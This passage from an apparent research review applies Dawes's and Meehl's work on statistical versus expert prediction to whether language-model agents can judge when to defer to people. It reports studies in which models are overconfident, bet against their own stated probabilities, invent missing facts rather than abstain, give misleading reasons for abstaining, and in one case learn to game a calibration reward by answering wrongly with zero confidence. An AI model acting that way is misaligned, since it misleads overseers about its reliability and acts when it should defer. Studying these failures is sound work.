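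Dawes found that a good rule often doesn't need carefully fitted weights. Using data from several earlier studies, he and Corrigan made 10,000 equations for each, with random weights but fixed signs, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows correlations with the outcome. The last column is for weights fitted by regression and tested on new cases.

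| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

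Random weights beat the average judge in every row, and equal weights did better still. The judges' figure of 0.19 in the last row is rough because it comes from only 23 students. Random weights also did about as well as the models of Goldberg's clinicians, which suggests that those models succeeded mainly by being consistent, and that the clinicians' particular weights contributed little.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues usually rank cases in much the same order. Take two unrelated cues, X and Y, on the same scale. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y give double weight to different cues, yet their correlation is 0.80. If the cues themselves have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93. Accuracy therefore falls only slightly as the weights move away from the best ones, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". Equal weights also can't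 overfit.

Equal weights work only under certain conditions. Someone has to choose relevant cues and know which direction each one points, and Dawes thinks experts are indispensable for this. The cues also need to be on a common scale, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate. Equal weights still do badly if one cue matters far more than the rest. Suppose one cue has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and four others have 0.05 each, all unrelated to one another. The sum of all five has a correlation of 0.36 with the outcome, so the strong cue alone would predict better.

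Equal weights lose their advantage when there is enough data to fit better ones. Dawes puts the turning point at 15 or 20 cases per cue. Equal weights beat regression on the grades data, which had 90 students and 10 cues, but regression did much better on the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients and 11 cues.

Researchers still disagree about how often regression beats simple weights in practice. *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions* (Dana and Dawes, 2004) recommends simple weights in almost every situation a social scientist is likely to meet. *Simpler Isn't Better* partially replicates Dana and Dawes's simulations with settings it describes as more plausible, and recommends ordinary regression unless researchers have strong prior knowledge of how the cues relate to the outcome. Regression is probably the better default for a company with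 plenty of recorded outcomes, while equal weights are a reasonable starting point for one with only a few dozen.

Dawes's critics Remus and Jenicke argued that correlations ignore the costs of different mistakes, an objection that matters more for agents. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a set, so a good ranking is enough. That answer works for a refund department that sends its staff a fixed number of requests a day, but not for an agent that must compare one action's probability with a threshold of 0.95. To get that probability, someone must still use past outcomes to convert the equal-weights score.

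### Heuristics

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues take a more favourable view of human judgement. They conclude from the success of crude rules that people may be right to ignore most of the available information. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that using less information can make predictions more accurate, depending on the environment. With Take The Best, one of the group's heuristics, a person judges which of two options ranks higher by checking cues in order of validity and stopping at the first one that distinguishes them. For example, someone guessing which of two cities is larger might check whether only one is a capital and, if so, choose it without checking anything else. In computer simulations, Take The Best matched or outperformed multiple regression.

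Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers tried to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly. A single number, the ratio of assets to liabilities, classified 80% correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better. If Dawes chose that ratio after seeing the results, the 80% overstates its accuracy.

Take The Best is itself a fixed procedure, so its success supports simple rules as much as it supports people. It would vindicate expert judgement only if experts used such heuristics consistently and on the right tasks, and the lens model studies give some reason to doubt that they do. Take The Best should do well where one cue outweighs all the lesser ones together, but Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's accuracy was lowest in such tasks, at 0.51, and highest where all the cues deserved equal weight,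 at 0.66. This isn't a direct test of Gigerenzer's view, because people in those studies usually made numerical estimates rather than choosing between two options.

### Base rates and feedback

The lens model can't detect neglect of base rates because it relies on correlations, which don't change if a judge overestimates every probability by the same amount. Goldberg's study excluded the problem by making the clinicians spread their ratings over a fixed distribution, so neglect of base rates can't explain why rules beat them. It probably explains part of the gap in other studies, since the advantage of statistical methods over mental health practitioners shrank when the practitioners knew the base rate.

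Neglecting base rates is a more serious fault in an agent that uses a threshold. Suppose a coding agent gets 200 of 1,000 difficult tasks right, and an automatic test passes 95% of the right solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. The test passes 190 right solutions and 40 wrong ones, so a solution that passes has an 83% chance of being right. If the agent's threshold is 95% and it assumes that a passing solution has a 95% chance of being right, it goes ahead when it should defer. That assumption would be correct only if half of all the solutions were right.

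Experts might correct such errors if they learned how their predictions turned out, but clinicians often don't find out. The feedback experts do get can also be misleading. Dawes describes a waiter who decides that certain customers are poor tippers, gives them worse service and gets a small tip as a result. Similarly, admissions officers may take an admitted student's success as proof of their judgement when the student did well because the programme is good. People also tend to remember their correct predictions, especially the ones that contradicted a formula. Dawes recommends that clinicians write down their predictions in advance and check them later.

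Knowing the outcomes may still not be enough to improve people's judgement. In the experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, people improved with practice, but there was no evidence that outcome feedback was responsible. Information about how the cues relate to the outcome did help. In a noisy task, a single outcome is a poor guide to whether the judgement was good, so it doesn't teach people much about how to weight the cues. These findings are hard to reconcile with the dispute over COMPAS, in which people matched the risk tool when they got feedback but did worse than it in a study without feedback. Feedback may have taught them how common reoffending was, which a correlation wouldn't reflect.

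Weather forecasters get unusually quick and reliable feedback. Kaufmann and Wittmann included a study of four forecasters, two of them students, who predicted temperature and precipitation. Replacing the forecasters with models of their own judgments did not improve the forecasts on any of the four tasks. Feedback may have made the forecasters consistent, but tomorrow's temperature is also much easier to predict than a person's behaviour.

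### Does a language model share these weaknesses?

A language model usually writes by sampling, picking each piece of text at random in proportion to its probability. If someone asks twice how sure it is that a refund is correct, it may write "97%" once and "85%" the next time. The analogy with experts fails for this kind of random inconsistency, because an operator can remove it from a model but a hospital can't remove it from its clinicians. If the model always picks the most probable text, and the software and hardware are set up to give repeatable results, the same input gives exactly the same output.

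A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still be inconsistent between cases. Two customers may have identical grounds for a refund but describe them differently. If the model's confidence depends on their wording, it treats equivalent cases differently, and R_s in the lens model is still below 1. This part of the analogy may well hold, and anyone can test it by rewording requests without changing the facts.

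The remedies for human inconsistency also apply to AI models. An operator could ask the model for its confidence several times and average the answers. If the counsellor's low R_s of 0.75 came entirely from random noise, averaging five independent attempts would raise it to 0.93 and the accuracy from 0.41 to 0.50. But Goldberg averaged the judgments of 29 people, who could make different mistakes. Five answers from one model may all rest on the same misreading of the task, which averaging can't correct.

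An operator could also copy Goldberg's method and fit an equation that predicts the model's own confidence from recorded facts, such as the size of the refund and the age of the account. This requires no data on outcomes, so it could be useful before a company has any. It would remove the effects of wording, but it would also discard anything the model had noticed that wasn't in the recorded facts.

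A model was trained on far more text about what tends to go wrong with code or payments than any clinician has read, but it may not have learned how much each fact matters for one company's refunds. The company could test this by fitting one equation to outcomes and another to the model's confidence, then calculating G. Refund errors are rare, so it would need a large sample. If 95% of refunds are right, 500 records contain only about 25 mistakes.

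The analogy holds by default for base rates. A model has no information about how often it succeeds at a particular company's tasks unless someone supplies it, while a rule fitted to that company's records already includes the success rate. The company can easily put that rate in the model's instructions, but whether the model will weight it correctly is another empirical question.

Language models differ most from experts in the feedback they get. Once deployed, a model typically keeps no record of its past outcomes, so it may repeat a mistake with no more reason for doubt the second time. In this respect it is worse off than a clinician, who at least hears about some patients again. But developers can train a model on vast numbers of questions with known answers and reward it for stating accurate probabilities, which gives it more feedback than any clinician has ever had. The analogy with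 experts therefore fails, at least for tasks like those in training. How well the training carries over to a company's own tasks is uncertain.

The strongest reason to expect a fitted rule to beat a model's self-assessment is therefore that the rule is fitted to records of local feedback, which the model lacks. This advantage depends on the records being sound. A rule fitted to a company's refund records will repeat the waiter's mistake if the company counts a refund as correct whenever the agent reports success or nobody complains.

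The biggest unknown is the value of C for a language model judging its own work. For human judges C averaged 0.05, so a weighted sum of the cues lost very little by ignoring the judges' other knowledge. C may not be as low for the model, which has read the whole task and produced the answer itself, whereas a refund rule may have only four or five recorded facts. If C is large, a rule that leaves out the model's confidence will discard useful information.

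## How well do language models judge their own chances?

The claim that language models can judge their own answers goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which studied two probabilities. P(True) is a model's estimate that an answer it has given is correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is its estimate, made before answering, that it knows the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) cites the paper as showing that, with the right prompt, larger models' estimates of being correct are better calibrated.

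*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes a study of trivia questions in which models were generally at least as good as people at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones.

Judging its own chances is harder for an agent, which may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Even a good estimate is useful only if it changes what the agent does. Research from 2025 and 2026 is less encouraging on both points.

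### Handing over a decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from the GPT-5, Qwen3.5, Llama and Mistral families on records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose between acting on it and handing the decision to a person.

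In most runs the model also received a tip from a decision tree, a simple statistical predictor that sorts cases by their features. One tip was that 91% of loan applicants with credit scores above 700 had been approved. Because the tips varied in accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could plot how often each model deferred against its chance of being right. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it would defer half the time.

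These thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, whose fitted lines stay above half even for a tip that is always right. None of these thresholds was wrong in itself, because the models hadn't been told how serious an error would be. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with the smaller GPT-5-nano would raise its threshold from 53% to 91% without changing its instructions.

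DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the tips and comparing how often it deferred with and without them. If a model defers on 30% of cases both without a tip and when a tip is 85% accurate, its inferred estimate is 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

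The method is indirect, and a tip that mentions a 15% error rate may itself make a model more cautious. The model would then look overconfident when the tip is removed. The differences between tasks are harder to explain this way. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 on toxic comments, so correcting the average would fix neither error.

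DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told models that a wrong action was four times as bad as deferring, so a model should act only if its chance of being right is above 0.75. The table shows how often two of the models made the better choice when they had the tips.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
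| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B worked better still. Its training examples showed how to read the accuracy from the tip, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of deferring. The trained model chose correctly in essentially every case, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data. Without the tip, it was right about 84% of the time.

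Even the 84% overstates how well the model judges its own chances. Without a tip, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. If an error is twice as bad as deferring, the threshold is 0.5, so any figure in that range leads the model to go ahead, which is usually right. If an error is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 0.98, so the model defers, which is also usually right. But when an error was four times as bad, the threshold was 0.75, so the estimate mattered, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

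DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that reliable deferral benefits from training models to reason explicitly about uncertainty and costs. Their experiment is good evidence for the part about costs, but arguably evidence against the part about uncertainty, since the model succeeded when a statistical predictor supplied the probability and did much worse when it had to supply its own. However, the second condition was a hard test, because training had taught the model to read an accuracy figure but not to estimate one.

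### Long tasks

Programming is a convenient way to test self-assessment on longer jobs, because automatic tests show whether a code change works. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose typical solution changes about four files. One copy of a model wrote the solution, and another estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code. The second copy could look through the files but not run anything.

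| Model | Actual success | Mean estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their estimates hardly distinguished successes from failures. If anything, reading the finished code seems to have made the estimates worse. In one task about a browser's dark mode, the model gave itself a 45% chance beforehand because it doubted that it could find the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the AUROC columns could be due to chance, although the estimates made beforehand ranked the tasks better for all three models.

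Overconfidence alone would be easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates and cut their calibration error (the average gap between estimated and observed success rates) from 0.42 to 0.01. But the estimates have an AUROC of 0.58, so even after correction they can't differ much between good and bad solutions. They are close to the base-rate score, which gives every case the same probability, and an agent that defers when its estimate is below 0.95 would probably defer on every task.

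Asking the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate helped more. The share of failed solutions that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%, but the cost per task roughly doubled. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad solutions, so Platt scaling would have had the same effect at no extra cost.

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first step, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks that they went on to solve, which helped at first, but then it rose slowly on the others too. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 instead grew less confident as it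 worked. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, and the drop was about as large on successes as on failures.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models succeed at more programming tasks, so they are probably less overconfident. But a higher success rate can reduce overconfidence without making a model better at predicting which tasks it will fail, so the low AUROCs are more worrying than the inflated average estimates. For example, an agent that always estimates a 75% chance of success is very overconfident if it succeeds at 25% of its tasks and perfectly calibrated if it succeeds at 75%, but its estimates don't show which tasks it will fail in either case.

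Models' difficulty judging their own chances may be specific to coding tasks. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a small study of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found stated confidence useful for picking out wrong answers to structured questions but of little value on SWE-bench Verified. Answering a factual question depends on whether the model recalls the fact, while a coding task can fail at any of dozens of steps, some of which depend on files the model never opened.

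### Stated confidence or output probabilities?

All of these programming results rely on what the models said about themselves, but output probabilities seem to rank answers better. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on factual questions that require several pieces of evidence. The average probability of the words in its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, while its stated confidence was at chance, 0.50. Both were badly calibrated. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) also found that output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, in four larger models.

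Stated confidence tends to be better calibrated than output probabilities. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the two across seven models, along with a third method that asks the same question repeatedly and measures how often the answers agree. Output probabilities had by far the largest calibration error, and the other two methods were about equal. A company with records can correct calibration but not ranking, so output probabilities are probably better to start from if they are available. Anthropic, for example, doesn't provide them for its Claude models.

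Asking a model better questions about itself may help as much as interpreting its answers better. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including the effort a task had taken and their ability to do it. The best single rating for each model, usually effort or ability, predicted success better than confidence did, by an average of 7 to 10 points of AUROC. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but effort came out ahead too consistently for luck to explain. Effort was most informative on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability did better on recall tasks.

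Bhattacharyya and colleagues also combined the seven ratings. On the harder tasks, a rule fitted to all seven raised the AUROC by 0.11 for proprietary models and 0.17 for open ones, compared with a rule fitted to confidence alone. A plain average of the seven lowered it by about 0.10, because some of the ratings, such as how pleasant the task was, carried almost no information. Using Dawes's equal weights also required someone to choose relevant cues first. Like the social-work readers in Meehl's book, the models were better at noticing cues than at combining them.

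### Acting on an estimate

A model that estimates its chances well may still not act on the estimate. Pal and colleagues tested this with bets. They first told models that a coin was fair and that a betting market put heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models bet exactly the right amounts. The models then gave their own probabilities for questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and bet on those questions at the market's odds. Although they were told to follow their beliefs, each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their own probabilities more than half the time.

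Deference to the market can't easily explain why a model would bet against its own estimate. The model might reasonably revise its estimate after seeing the market's odds, but moving part of the way towards them should make it bet less, not switch sides. If its estimate is 80% and the market's odds imply 60%, any compromise is still above 60% and still favours betting that the event will happen.

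In another test, models answering trivia questions could use a search tool that reliably gave correct answers. Most searched somewhat more when their confidence was low, but for some pairings of model and method, the correlation between confidence and searching was close to zero. Good calibration was a weak predictor of which models would act consistently, with an average correlation of 0.17 across all the experiments.

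Kumaran and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They recorded four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with abstention allowed. Confidence in the first round predicted which questions a model would skip in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of the other factors they tested, such as the question's topic. To check that confidence was the cause, they altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. It abstained less when they added a pattern typical of confident answers and more when they added the opposite pattern.

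Barkan and colleagues also found that models act on their estimates. They offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, with even odds that the model could do the work. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high. After learning from its failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts and its profits rose, but it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete.

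The results conflict partly because the studies differ in how directly the action follows from the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked for a probability and a decision on the same contract, which may have kept the two consistent. Kumaran and colleagues' models only had to skip a question they had found hard. Betting against a market takes an extra step, though the stronger models managed it in the coin toss, when someone gave them the probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model had the same pattern of success and failure.

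Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models abstain on hard tasks and found large differences between them. The table shows each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer.

| Model | Had to answer | Could abstain | Considered effort first | Considered effort, ability and confidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
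| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

Thinking about effort and ability clearly helped Claude and DeepSeek. Gemini's ratings also became more informative, but it still answered almost every question. After improving, even Claude was wrong on most of the questions it chose to answer.

A company can avoid this gap between estimate and action by having ordinary software make the final decision. The model outputs its confidence, and the software pauses the action if that number is below the threshold. This doesn't make the estimate more accurate, but it prevents the model from acting against it.

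### Offering "unknown" as an answer

Another drawback of letting the model choose when to abstain is that small changes to the prompt can alter how often it does so. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on logic problems whose answer was either true or false. With only those two options, the models were right 79% of the time. When "Unknown" became a third option, they chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

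The label on the option to abstain hardly mattered. Models chose it almost as often when it read "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and one wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When Ling and colleagues removed the option, the models solved about 66% of the problems they had skipped, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Yet when asked why they had abstained, they nearly always replied that the problem was unanswerable.

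This abstention is more defensible than Ling and colleagues suggest; they regard most of it as a bad habit learned in training. First, the models did worse on the skipped problems than on the full set, so they were skipping harder ones. An agent with a 95% threshold should defer when its chance of being right is 66%. Second, "unknown" is a proper answer in logic, meaning that the premises don't settle the matter, so removing the option implies that they do.

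Adding an option changed the abstention rate by a third even though the consequences of errors stayed the same, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on a model to decide when to defer. The effect was small on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects, and it was weaker in larger models. A refund agent's choice between "approve", "refuse" and "ask a person" looks more like the logic problems than the multiple-choice questions, so its operator should check whether the wording of the third option affects the agent's decisions.

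Models can also fail to abstain when no good answer exists. Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one question, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give, but states only the dose per kilogram and not the dog's weight. They tested 20 models, the newest from early 2025, and found that larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining such questions.

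Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics, where their accuracy had improved. They often invented the missing information. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped, with little increase in needless abstention. The 24% figure comes from early reasoning models and may not describe current ones.

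### Training models to predict their own success

Overconfidence in reasoning models comes partly from how developers train them. The usual method, reinforcement learning, gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore gets an average reward of 0.1, while admitting ignorance gets 0. The reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model was.

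Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their model states a confidence q along with its answer, and loses the squared difference between q and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This penalty is the Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 at a stated confidence of 60%, but only 0.24 at 95%. With honest reporting, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

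The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both on the kind of question used in training and averaged over six other question sets. The separate classifier is a second model of the same size, trained on records of the first model's right and wrong answers.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, familiar questions | Calibration error, familiar | AUROC, new questions | Calibration error, new |
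|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Model after ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Model after training with the new reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The new reward lowered accuracy on the familiar questions by less than one percentage point. It also made the model better at estimating its own chances than an equally large external predictor, and the lead in AUROC was widest on unfamiliar questions. This is some of the best evidence for self-assessment. However, the comparison involves one small model and short questions, and a calibration error of 0.21 is far too large for a threshold of 0.95 unless someone corrects the estimates with local records.

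A badly chosen reward can destroy a model's accuracy. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests this reward on a 3-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy on questions of medium difficulty fell to zero, with a calibration error of only 0.005. Research on better rewards continues with work such as *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

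An agent would often do better if it knew its chances before starting. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trained six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to read a question and decide whether to attempt it or pass it to a stronger system. Each model first tried every question five times to establish which ones it could solve. Reinforcement learning then rewarded decisions that matched those results.

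They scored the decisions with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the "attempt" and "pass on" decisions equally. On mathematics, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.51 to 0.80. Judging from agreement among five complete answers scored 0.78 but took much more computation. The gains on science questions were smaller, from 0.42 to 0.64 for the same model.

The training method mattered a great deal. Models trained to copy the correct decisions kept only 34% of their ability in mathematics on average, and 20% in science, so they were learning to judge an ability they were losing. Reinforcement learning left the models' ability intact. It also beat classifiers that read an unchanged model's internal activity; those classifiers scored about 0.70 on mathematics.

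Some of the skill carried over to new subjects. Before training, the two smallest models attempted all 722 programming problems. After training on mathematics or science alone, they passed some on, and one model's best score rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and the other's from 0.41 to 0.63. The 4-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics, attempted 91% of the easiest problems in an unfamiliar mathematics collection and 6% of the hardest. When it could pass questions to a much larger model, the pair answered 80% correctly, compared with 69% for the small model alone and 86% for the large one alone. Sending the same number of questions to the large model at random gave 72%.

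These gains are real, but Yang and colleagues trained the model to a looser standard than an agent needs. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if the model got it right in at least one of five attempts, and a model that is right one time in five should almost never act without review. The training also produces a yes-or-no decision, so an operator can't raise the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 when errors become more serious. Both limits come from the choice of training target. A developer could instead train on success in a single attempt and ask for a probability.

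The best results came from changing the weights of the model that does the task, which a company that rents a closed model often can't do. Unless the developer has trained the model to judge its own chances, the company has to rely on better prompts and on corrections to the model's estimates, fitted to the company's own records.

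## Does a model know things about itself that an outsider cannot learn?

The best argument for letting a model decide when to defer is that it may have information nobody else has. Suppose someone asks a model what year Thabo Mbeki was born. An outsider with a record of the model's past answers can work out that it often gets birth years wrong, especially for obscure people. But perhaps only the model can tell whether it has recalled this particular year or made up a plausible one.

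Private information here means information about a model's chance of being right that an outsider can't recover from the question, the answer and the model's record. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for people's special knowledge of their own minds.

An accurate self-report doesn't prove that a model has private information about itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an apparent case of introspection in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But when asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature at least as accurately.

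Researchers therefore train one model to predict whether its own answers are right, train a second model on the same records to predict whether the first model's answers are right, and see which predicts better. The two models should be about equally capable, because a much stronger one might predict better just by knowing more of the right answers.

### Two models predict each other

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two open models of similar size. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and a judge model with the answer key marked their answers. The researchers then trained each model on about 10,000 marked cases to predict whether its own answers or the other model's were correct, and tested it on about 3,500 more. One version of the predictor saw the question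 and the answer, and another saw only the question.

When the predictors saw only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. We can learn little from these figures, because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been as accurate as either model. AUROC is more informative because it does not depend on the base rate.

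| Predictor | Whose answers | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen's | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen's | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama's | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama's | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models, probably because it is the stronger model. If strength were the only factor, Qwen's lead would be the same for both models. When shown only the question, Qwen led by 0.031 on its own answers and by 0.006 on Llama's. Half the difference between these leads, about 0.01, is a rough estimate of the advantage a model has in predicting itself. When the answer was shown, Qwen's lead was larger on Llama's answers than on its own, and the same calculation gives a disadvantage of about 0.02.

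It makes sense that a model would be at a disadvantage in judging its own answers when the predictor can see them. A model that gave a wrong answer because it had learned something false will probably approve of that answer on review, while another model may know better. A similar pattern appeared in a test of five smaller models that judged one another without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, but its AUROC was lower on its own answers (0.794) than on the others' (0.819 to 0.844). The pattern didn't hold for Mistral-7B, the weakest judge for most of the models, which did best on its own answers.

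### One predictor for many models

If models have no special insight into themselves, a single predictor could serve many of them. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and labeled each answer with the model that produced it. They call the result a Generalized Correctness Model.

A small predictor assessed Llama3-70B's MMLU answers more accurately than the model's own P(True) did. Its AUROC was 0.849, against 0.584 for P(True), and its calibration error was 0.025, against 0.200. At a selective risk of 5%, the predictor raised coverage by 30 points, so about 300 more answers per 1,000 questions would be released without review at the same error rate.

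The comparison favors the predictor, which had learned from eight models' marked answers, while Llama had received no training in judging itself. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama on its own record, its AUROC rose to 0.788, so training on outcomes accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. The predictor's lead was also much smaller over Qwen3-32B, a newer reasoning model. Qwen3-32B's untrained P(True) had an AUROC of 0.861, and the predictor's was 0.877, even though it had seen none of that model's record. Current models may be closer to Qwen3-32B than to Llama in how well they judge themselves.

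The predictor is also a second language model fitted to outcomes, which makes it much more complex than a refund rule that weighs four or five recorded facts. When it predicted the success of another model, Llama3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.781 with the question alone, 0.852 with the option that model had chosen, and 0.890 with the full response. So it relied partly on how difficult the questions were, partly on what it had learned about the subject, and partly on wording, such as the difference between "4" and "I believe the answer is 4". Its success is good evidence for external predictors in general but doesn't show that a short equation would do as well.

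The predictor transferred better to new models than to new kinds of question. After training on MMLU, it was as good as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, at ranking TriviaQA answers by how likely they were to be correct (0.896 against 0.895). But its probabilities were less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.105 compared with the other predictor's 0.023. Xiao and colleagues cut the error to 0.031 by fitting a correction curve to 5% of the new data.

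The method also worked on Spider, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. A predictor trained on six models' queries had an AUROC of 0.891 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.929 for Llama3.1-8B, compared with 0.838 and 0.901 for predictors trained on one model each. But a database query is a single output, not a long agent task. All of these predictors also worked from text, without direct access to the activity inside the model as it answered, where private information is most likely to be.

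### Reading a model's internal activity

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a very simple probe of a model's internal activity. They recorded the activity at one layer just after the model had read a question and before it had written anything. They averaged this activity separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity, and a new question's score is how far its activity lies along that direction.

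They used trivia questions to build the probe for each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other subjects. They compared it with the models' stated confidence and with an outside predictor trained on the same trivia questions. The predictor's only input was a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by an OpenAI model. The table shows each method's AUROC averaged over the six models.

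| Questions | Probe | Outside predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used in training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
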